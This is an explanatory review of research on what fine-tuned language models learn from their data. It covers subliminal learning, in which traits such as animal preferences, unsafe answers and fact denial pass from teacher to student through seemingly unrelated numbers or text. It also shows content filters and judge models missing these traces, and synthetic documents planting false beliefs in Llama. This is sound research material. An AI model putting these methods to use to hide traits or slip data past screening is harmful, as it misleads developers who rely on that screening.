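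Training on true facts can also cause errors if the facts are new to the model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained the model only on known facts. The drop shrank to about 2 points when they penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself.

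New facts also take longer to learn. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones when its performance on a separate set of questions peaked. Stopping training at that point avoided most of the harm. Stopping early might also reduce how many isolated errors the model learns, since it must memorise each one separately, but it would do little to prevent an error that follows a simple rule.

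### False examples within a prompt

Models can also copy errors from a prompt, without any training. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave older models such as GPT-J a prompt with up to 40 labelled examples and asked them to label a new one. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way; for example, every sport might be labelled "animal". With 40 examples, these labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, so consistent errors were again more harmful.

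Halawi and colleagues also examined the model's predictions at intermediate layers. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples up to about the middle layers. It then fell with false examples, and switching off the later layers raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37% to 48%. The researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some of these heads copied labels from earlier examples of the same class, and removing five of them closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples.

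As in *Knowingly Wrong*, the model gave the wrong answer even though it contained information that favoured the right one. But here the weights never changed, so deleting the false examples from the prompt removes their effect. After SFT, the error is in the weights and can appear in a conversation with no examples.

### How varied demonstrations help

Suppose every customer in the training data who reports a damaged item also happens to write in capitals, and the employee always offers them a replacement. A model could learn to offer replacements in response to either the damage or the capitals. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

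We can now add 50 reports of damage in ordinary letters, which get a replacement, and 50 complaints in capitals about something else, which don't. If each rule gives a probability of 0.99 to the decision it predicts, the total loss on these 100 examples is about 460 for the capitals rule and about 1 for the damage rule. Both sets are necessary, because with only the first, the model could still learn to offer a replacement for either damage or capitals. In the music-toy experiment, the first action in the BC pattern varied for a similar reason.

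The new examples need correct answers, though. A teacher model that relies on capitals will offer replacements to the wrong customers, so the examples it labels will repeat that mistake, however varied they are.

Using several demonstrators can help with errors that only one person makes. Suppose five employees share the work equally and each is wrong about refunds to a different country. For each of those countries, 80% of the answers are correct, so a model that picks the most likely answer gets all five right. If one employee had written everything, the model would have learned that person's error as the rule. Using several demonstrators doesn't help if all five rely on the same outdated page, because they all give the same wrong answer.

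## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

Anyone who knows what to look for can find a wrong delivery time or a stray goblin in the training text and delete it. But in subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In their best-known example, a student picked up its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers.

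### The standard experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
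4. They take a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt about cats, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

The word "cat" never appears in the student's training numbers, but the student may now reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Researchers usually also train a control student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, to check that the preference doesn't come from training on numbers in general.

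According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through code and reasoning traces, and from teachers whose preference came from fine-tuning. Scientific American reports that students became more likely to give dangerous answers after training on numbers from a teacher that gave such answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

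More complicated behaviour can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name, and a student picked up this rule from number sequences that contained neither names nor French.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, traits transferred mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model. To see why a shared starting point helps, let the student's parameters be $\theta$ and the teacher's be $\theta + D$, where $D$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the model's outputs on the training prompts, a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. Because $D$ is small, the teacher's outputs on these prompts differ from the student's by about $JD$.

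Suppose we train the student to match the teacher's outputs, using half the squared difference as the loss. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the student's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J D$$

To check whether this step goes towards the teacher, we take its product with $D$:

$$D^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

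Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher, and it points at least partly towards the teacher whenever the two models' outputs on the training prompts differ. This holds even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and $D = (0.1, 0.3)$. The model's number output is the sum of the parameters, and its preference for cats is the second parameter. The teacher's number output is 0.4 higher than the student's, so the step raises both parameters by $0.4\eta$. This increases the student's preference for cats, although we trained it only on numbers.

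If the number output were the first parameter minus the second, the step would be $(-0.2\eta, 0.2\eta)$. Its dot product with $D$ would be $0.04\eta$, which is still positive, but the first parameter would move away from the teacher's. The guarantee covers only the overall direction, and a trait that depended only on the first parameter would get weaker.

The guarantee is stronger if $D$ came from a single training step on the trait itself, because moving along $D$ then reduces the teacher's training loss. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a result of this kind, and also shows that other terms appear that can interfere when the teacher has trained for many steps.

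Suppose the student comes from a different model, with Jacobian $J'$. The trait still changes the teacher's outputs by $JD$, but training on them now moves the student's parameters by $\eta J'^\top JD$. The product of this step with $D$ is $\eta\,(J'D)^\top(JD)$, which, unlike a square, can have either sign. If the teacher's number output is the sum of its two parameters and the student's is its first parameter minus its second, the product is $-0.08\eta$, so training on the same numbers would reduce this student's preference for cats.

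Li and colleagues tested the idea on a small image classifier, following an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra "ghost" outputs that mean nothing. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits without training its ghost outputs, but these changed anyway because all the outputs share the network's earlier layers. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learned to match only the ghost outputs, on images of random noise. It became much better than chance at recognising digits, although it had never seen one in training. The method didn't work when the student and teacher had different starting weights.

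The calculation doesn't quite fit the experiment with cats, though, because the teacher and student there have identical parameters and only the prompt differs, so $D$ is zero. The argument applies only if the prompt acts like a small change to the parameters. The student is also trained on sampled numbers, not the teacher's full output probabilities, so each example is only noisy evidence of the difference between teacher and student.

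### What carries the trait

One explanation is that the probabilities of some tokens are linked, because a model has many more tokens than internal dimensions for scoring them and so can't adjust each one independently. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of seemingly unrelated tokens such as "087". They call such tokens entangled. A teacher that likes owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to write "owl".

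Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that this explanation doesn't account for why a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the word should appear in answers to that question too. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who removed the entangled tokens from the training data and still found transfer.

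Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to what they call divergence tokens. At most positions in a list, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same thing. At a few, several digits are about equally plausible, and the prompt determines which one the teacher writes. A teacher that loves cats might write 6 where one that loves owls would write 7. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the loss eliminates the effect. That is good evidence that the information is in these tokens, but it doesn't explain how learning to write 6 makes a model prefer cats.

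To address that question, Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the prompt about cats made to the teacher's activations, the values a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. They treated this change as a steering vector, a fixed list of values that researchers add to the activations to shift a model's behaviour. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its prompt. The preference did transfer when they removed the prompt and added the vector. Fine-tuning had also shifted the student's activations in a very similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the behaviour.

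This would also fill the gap in the calculation. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing a constant term in that layer, so a prompt that acts like a steering vector also acts like a small change to the parameters.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, steered teachers with a vector instead of a prompt. The students' activations shifted in a similar direction, mostly at the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher. The researchers then trained a new vector on the number lists alone, and it closely matched the original. The numbers must therefore contain quite precise information about the vector, even though a person reading them would see nothing unusual.

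The steering account is less successful at predicting which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the steering vector never produced the preference in their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the four transferred to students. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model by changing the training settings. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

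Sometimes the numbers' frequencies are enough to transfer some of a teacher's bias. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, ignoring the prompt and the rest of the list. Training on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in somewhat larger OLMo models. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, so the information may lie in different places in different models.

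### How much depends on the training settings

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. The adapter adds to each weight matrix the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. The number of columns in the thin matrix is the adapter's rank. A rank-1 adapter can change each weight matrix in only one direction, while a rank-256 adapter can change it in up to 256.

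Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. But they had used the same learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, the rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student.

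The 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer at each rank. They also tried choosing the learning rate at which the model best predicted unseen number lists, as a developer who wasn't trying to transfer a preference might. The preference for cats still transferred more at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

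A low rank is a form of regularization, which restricts how freely training can change a model. Feng and colleagues found that regularization strengthened subliminal learning, even though developers often use it to limit side effects. They trained students on 10,000 lists and added a penalty that shrank the adapter's values after every step. An L2 penalty shrinks each value in proportion to its size, while an L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount, which sets many values to zero.

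| Adapter | Penalty | Student names the cat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 62 |
| Rank 128 | None | 0 |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 80 |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 78 |
| Rank 256 | L1 | 71 |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 79 |

More data also strengthened transfer. Students of rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but students of every rank, and a fully fine-tuned one, acquired it strongly from 500,000. Adding new lists helped more than repeating the same ones. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800.

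Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each list pushes the student 0.01 units towards liking cats, plus one unit at random towards or away from them. Over 10,000 lists, the consistent pushes add up to 100, and the random ones typically leave a total of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ as well. Over a million lists, the totals are 10,000 and about 1,000, so the preference stands out clearly. Repeating the same lists multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it doesn't help. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which it has to recover the underlying vector from many noisy observations.

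Regularization may help for a related reason. Liking cats makes every list slightly easier to predict, while memorising a list helps only with that list, so a student with little room to memorise has to rely more on liking cats. Feng and colleagues propose much the same explanation, and add that a more complicated trait should need a higher rank. In their preliminary results, the rule about French and female names did transfer best at ranks 3 to 8, not at rank 1. But they used only one teacher for that trait, so the best rank might instead reflect how that teacher was trained.

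More data can also make transfer more accurate. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on little data often acquired a preference for a related animal, such as lions when the teacher loved tigers. The teacher's animal gained more than any alternative for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. In another experiment, where the teacher had an "evil" system prompt, a model judged 10.7% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who tests a small sample of a dataset before using all of it could therefore miss the problem.

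How often the trait appears also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-32 student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using the model's default system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal when that prompt was present, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. This is an example of conditionalization, or learning a behaviour that appears mainly when the prompt resembles the training prompt. Conditionalization also makes inoculation prompting possible.

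Some models seem much less susceptible than others. Morgulis and Hewitt tried the usual method of prompting the teacher on four models and found meaningful transfer only in Qwen2.5-7B. When they steered the teacher with a vector instead, the preference transferred in all four, even with full fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimizer, the procedure that uses the slope of the loss to update the parameters. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with the simplest optimizer, plain stochastic gradient descent, and thought that transfer required one that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Feng and colleagues found transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent when they trained on 100,000 different lists, but not when they repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps.

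A small experiment can easily miss this effect, but it isn't just an artifact of LoRA. Small adapters, penalties and large datasets are all normal practice and make it stronger. But the effect doesn't seem to build up when each model in a chain trains on the previous one's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through successive generations and found that they weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

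### Do the two models have to be the same?

Later experiments have found some transfer between different models, though it is usually weak. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million lists of numbers, which Qwen2.5-7B had written when prompted to love cats. The Qwen2.5-7B student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

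To vary what the teacher and student had in common, Tang and colleagues used versions of a small Pythia model that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. Because results varied a lot between runs, they counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
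|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Some transfer remained even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. In 14% of those runs the student beat every control, with a median rise of 2.5 points. So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but in Pythia it makes a very large difference. This is consistent with the calculation, which guarantees a step towards the teacher only when the two models start out the same. Otherwise the step can go either way, but models that learned from similar text may be alike enough that it goes towards the teacher more often than not.

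Shared training data, like shared starting weights, can help a student pick up its teacher's traits. Among OLMo models, 48% of students that shared only the teacher's original training data beat every control, compared with 37% of those that shared only its starting weights.

### Phantom transfer

Transfer between model families is much stronger when the teacher writes ordinary sentences. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Google's Gemma 3 12B was told to express a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan while it answered everyday instructions. A filter with a long list of keywords removed answers that mentioned the subject. GPT-5-mini then checked each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the subject, and the answer was discarded if any check found a trace. Students from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families all acquired the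 preferences, about as strongly when the student was a different model from the teacher as when it was the same one. Draganov and colleagues later named this phantom transfer.

This "isn't strictly subliminal", according to the post, because some answers still have associations with the subject. Asked for a colour that describes joy, the teacher that loved Catholicism answered "Gold" and the one that loved the United Kingdom answered "Cornflower blue". Asked for a metaphor about homework, the Catholic teacher answered "A thorny crown". The students' mistakes also suggest that they learned from the meaning of the answers. Some students of the teacher that loved Stalin preferred Lenin, and under the strictest filter a preference for Catholicism became one for Eastern Orthodoxy.

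A reader of the post gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand answers from each dataset, explained the method and asked it to guess each dataset's subject. It identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia when the subject was Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan.

Feng and colleagues looked for traces of Catholicism in the Catholic data that Draganov and colleagues released. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A stronger judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers then generated new data with the same teacher and filtered it with Gemini. At rank 1, students trained on this data named Catholicism about half as often. Much of phantom transfer therefore seems to come from meaning that the first filters missed. The rest could come from even subtler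 associations or from something closer to subliminal learning. The experiment, which used one training run, can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why deleting the traces often fails

If a trait leaves traces in certain digits, one could ban the teacher from writing them. Kim and Choi (2026) tried this repeatedly in *A balloon effect*. Each time, they found the digit that a biased teacher overused most compared with a neutral one, banned it in that position and generated new lists. A teacher with a preference for slugs slightly overused 8 as the second digit. When that was banned, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when that was banned, 8 as the third digit.

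Kim and Choi tested 16 traits in two models and six formats, such as numbers and one-line code, for a total of 192 combinations. In 102 of them, the first ban led the model to overuse a new character. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral prompts. When the researchers banned all digits, a teacher model that loved snails wrote "Snail" over and over. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote words like "snip".

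But a student doesn't necessarily learn from a trace that remains in the data. For a pair of teachers that loved ravens and snails, the widest ban left their character frequencies 81% as different as before, but it cut the transfer to students to a quarter. Kim and Choi also intervened on a small group of the teacher's components that wrote the trait into its output. This halved the transfer while the teacher still wrote ordinary numbers. The same intervention on random components had no detectable effect.

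Filtering by topic can fail simply because the data contains almost nothing on that topic to remove. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* describes a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, that often denies documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors. Its answers to 20,000 general prompts became training data for a small Llama model. A classifier flagged only four of them as related to sensitive topics in China. With those four removed, the student still denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% before training. Ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely cause because the two models come from different families. General political content in the answers may be a better explanation.

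Adding data worked better than removing it. The student's rate of denial fell to about 5% when the training data also included 660 questions about China answered by a more honest model. As with the complaints in capital letters, the extra examples directly contradicted the unwanted rule, so nobody had to find out which of the original answers had taught it.

### Is this overimitation?

A child who overimitates with the clear box has seen the rod hit the barrier and could have noticed that this step was superfluous. The student has nothing similar to notice in a list of numbers. Any plausible continuation satisfies the prompt, so 6 is as good as 7, and writing 6 isn't an extra step that the student could have left out.

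The student does copy something incidental, a slight excess of certain digits, and the SFT loss explains that just as it explains "Cheers". But the preference for cats, which isn't in the demonstration, is a by-product of how this particular student's parameters change to fit the digits. A student built on another model can learn from the same lists and acquire hardly any of the preference. Even the opaque box is a poor comparison, because a child who watches that demonstration at least knows what the adult did.

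*Covert Influence Between Language Models* distinguishes signals that a person could find by reading a text from signals that affect only a model trained on it. Phantom transfer seems to involve at least some of the first kind. If an answer compares homework to a thorny crown, an attentive reader could notice the religious flavour and decide that it was irrelevant to the request. A student model that picks up a liking for Catholicism from such answers is therefore somewhat closer to a child who copies an adult's mannerisms. The transfer in the number experiments is better described as a side effect of training.

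## Whether a source's stated authority changes what a model learns

SFT treats every demonstration as correct, so telling a model that its support answers come from an expert can affect what the model learns only through what it associates with that description. Most research on whether it does is about facts, such as who a name refers to or how hot an oven should be, and very little is about style or quirks.

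### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that a model can learn more from one source than from another, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released in 2023. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on data about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. They replaced most of the names with made-up aliases, so a training example might pair a question about what "xyz" did with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples, called definitions, linked each alias to a person, such as xyz to Cleopatra. Every definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that stood for its source.

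In stage one, the definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. If a definition with this reliable tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The definitions with the other tag never did. One might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model could learn the difference between them only from the data.

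Stage two contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people, and no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. But when the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 random seeds, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people.

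The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition. So the model learned to reproduce both equally well, but it made more use of the reliable ones when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this has to do with the direction of the training updates. A small training step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{definition}} \cdot g_{\text{question}}$$

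where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $g$ is a gradient, the list of slopes of one loss with respect to the parameters. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and both gradients have length 10. The step then lowers the definition's own loss by about 1. It lowers the question's loss by 0.3 if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.3, and by only 0.1 if the cosine is 0.1. Two definitions can therefore be equally easy to learn but differ in how much they help with questions. The researchers found that the gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. They don't know exactly why stage one produces this alignment.

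They also trained a probe to identify, from the model's activations, which tag an alias's definition had carried, but it failed. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve the source when it answers. The tag seems to act earlier, when the model learns the definition.

When the researchers asked directly for the name of the person behind an alias, the gap between the two tags was larger, but definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before stage two, did better than those with the reliable one. If the model had learned to favour the reliable source, the reliable tag should have done better than the new one. The researchers can't explain this, although the reliable tag did do better when they merged the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to favour a good one.

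A tag's general reliability could also outweigh the evidence about a particular definition. In a variation where each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was true in 95% of cases, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers showed which definitions were true.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two named sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

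| How often TechNews was right in training (%) | How often the model gave TechNews's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model sided with it 92% of the time, which is closer to always picking the more reliable source than to matching its accuracy. However, the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave the way the more reliable source said a chatbot behaved, their early results were inconclusive. These findings therefore may not apply to habits and style, which are matters of behavior.

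*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as cases where the model sees answers that fit one source's claims and infers that the source is reliable because that best explains the answers. But neither experiment included a statement that a source was reliable. The sources' authority came from their track record, whereas the adult in the music-toy experiment by Buchsbaum and colleagues simply acted as though she knew how the toy worked.

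### Labelling experts and novices

Labels can also help a model separate good demonstrations from bad ones. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) trained small models from scratch on routes across a grid in which some squares carried a penalty. An expert always took the best route. A novice ignored the penalties, and an expert took over after the novice made two moves in a row through penalized squares. In some datasets, labels marked which parts of a route came from the expert and which from the novice.

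When only 500 of 100,000 routes came from an expert acting alone, models trained without labels almost never found the best route. Models trained with labels found it 30% of the time on average when the test prompt included the expert label, but failed completely when it didn't. This is conditionalization again, since the models had learned both expert and novice behavior and the label determined which they imitated. Labelling only some of the data made the models less dependent on the label, but without it in the prompt they still found the best route only about as often as experts appeared in the data.

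A company could use the same approach to separate a trainee's mistakes from an experienced agent's answers. But the expert and the novice in this study took different routes, and the labels had no meaning before training, so the result doesn't show whether a model learns more from the same route when it is labeled "expert".

One can also leave out the labels and estimate expertise from the data, as *REALM* (2026) does for fine-tuning, knowing only which annotator wrote each answer. It treats an annotator's answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess. With $K$ possible answers, the probability that annotator $i$ gives answer $y$ is

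$$e_i\, p(y) + \frac{1 - e_i}{K}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the answer and $e_i$ is the annotator's estimated expertise, between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four possible answers and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.01. Ordinary SFT pushes that answer's logit up with a strength of 0.99. Under the mixture, the push is about 0.26 if the annotator's expertise is 0.9 and about 0.01 if it is 0.2, because a random guess becomes the likelier explanation.

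This lets a model discount a poor informant, much as a child can. But the estimate depends on what annotators write, so calling a trainee an expert wouldn't change it. The mixture also assumes that errors are random, so it poorly describes an employee who consistently gives the wrong refund time for Ireland.

### Documents that look credible

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) varied how credible a source looked without giving the model evidence of the source's track record. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to believe false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

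They then had Anthropic's Claude revise the documents, with as few other changes as possible. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, another used believable invented names, and a third removed affiliations and other marks of credibility. None of these revisions noticeably changed how far the model accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made many of the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

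Other changes mattered much more. When the researchers started from poor drafts, making the documents consistent with the same background story and stating the claim more directly both strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making them more realistic strengthened it much less, even though some drafts contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

These results don't really contradict the experiments with tags. Krasheninnikov's model was trained on data that showed which source's claims fitted the rest, while Llama had only its existing associations with famous names. The documents about cakes also all agreed, so the training data contained no conflict between sources. And belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, so credibility could add little at 40,000. A famous name might have more effect with fewer documents, or with two sets that contradicted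 each other.

### Documents labelled as false

An outright warning might affect what a model learns even if a respected name adds little. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. A third stated that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan".

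The notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could understand the notices, since it easily identified the documents as false when asked. But predicting the next token of a document doesn't require the model to apply that judgement, and the documents still gave it thousands of examples of the claim.

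An instruction to pretend was much more effective. The researchers turned the documents into chats and added a system prompt that set out the false story, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When tested without the system prompt after this training, the model didn't believe the claims. The same instruction was less effective when placed at the top of ordinary documents.

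Part of the reason may be that an instruction to pretend makes the false answers easy to predict, which weakens the training signal. But the longer notice also summarized the false story, so predictability probably isn't the whole explanation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training mostly changed how the model plays a role rather than how it ordinarily answers. If so, what the model learns depends less on whether it can recognize a text as false than on whether the prompt gives a reason for writing it anyway.

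The wording of a false statement can also affect what a model learns, even when the training data contains no label. In the experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues that changed one fact at a time, most models came to represent the falsehood as true after training on answers based on an imagined world. Models more often continued to represent the true fact when they trained on answers from a teacher told to assert the falsehood. Llama Guard, a classifier that screens text for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, so this screening did not reveal that one kind would cause more misalignment.

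A model may still absorb part of a statement that is explicitly negated. In a version of their experiment with no first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements as measured by questions about who an alias referred to, but not by questions about details such as the person's country.

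### Deference within a prompt

The effect of authority is much easier to see when the authority is stated in a prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", a particular wrong answer was right. In every model except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers the model had previously got right.

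The strength of the wording also mattered in all five open models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most, although both named the same wrong answer. In most of the eight models, the note also had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra found separate directions in the models' activations for endorsement by a source and endorsement by a user. In three model families, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the user direction had much less effect.

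*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also reports that more credible sources have more influence, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds clear preferences among sources when two of them disagree. But models that defer to authority don't always judge it well. According to *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B followed hints at similar rates whether the stated reliability was low or high. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models from the Gemma and Qwen families moved towards a hint even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time, which ought to count against the hint. None of the somewhat older models in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently relied on the right source, and Llama models tended to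 follow whichever source came first.

A model that defers to a "verified source" in a prompt could learn less from one in training. As with the instruction to end replies with "Cheers", a note that already makes the model likely to give an answer lowers the loss on that answer. Training on the answer then teaches the model less, and what it does learn may depend on the note being there. Kumar and Chopra's study did not test this, because none of its experiments trained a model on the notes.

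Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, gave models false claims written as tweets, blogs, news reports or research papers. The more credible the format, the less accurate the models' later answers. But the models read these texts in the prompt, and the result may not hold for training. They also fine-tuned one model, Alpaca, on such texts, but combined the results for all four formats, so we don't know whether format affected what it learned. Training reduced Alpaca's average accuracy less than prompting did, from 81.1% to 56.9% after LoRA training on 1,846 texts, compared with 39.4% after one text in the prompt.

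Training can, however, teach a model to defer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact stated beforehand in a "facts" tag. When the researchers then put a new false fact in the tag, the model often treated it as something it knew. This worked more often when they used more facts in training. As with Krasheninnikov's tags, the tag got its authority from what followed it in the training data.

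### Transmission or truth?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on information people already have. Children, they say, try to find out what is true about the world. If they are right, we should expect a child to care whether a source is knowledgeable, and a model to pass on what it receives.

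This accurately describes the SFT loss, and the documents labelled as false strongly support it, since the model learned their claims despite the labels. But it is too strong as a claim about everything models do with sources. Pythia learned less from a source that had been wrong, even though nobody had designed the training to produce that result.

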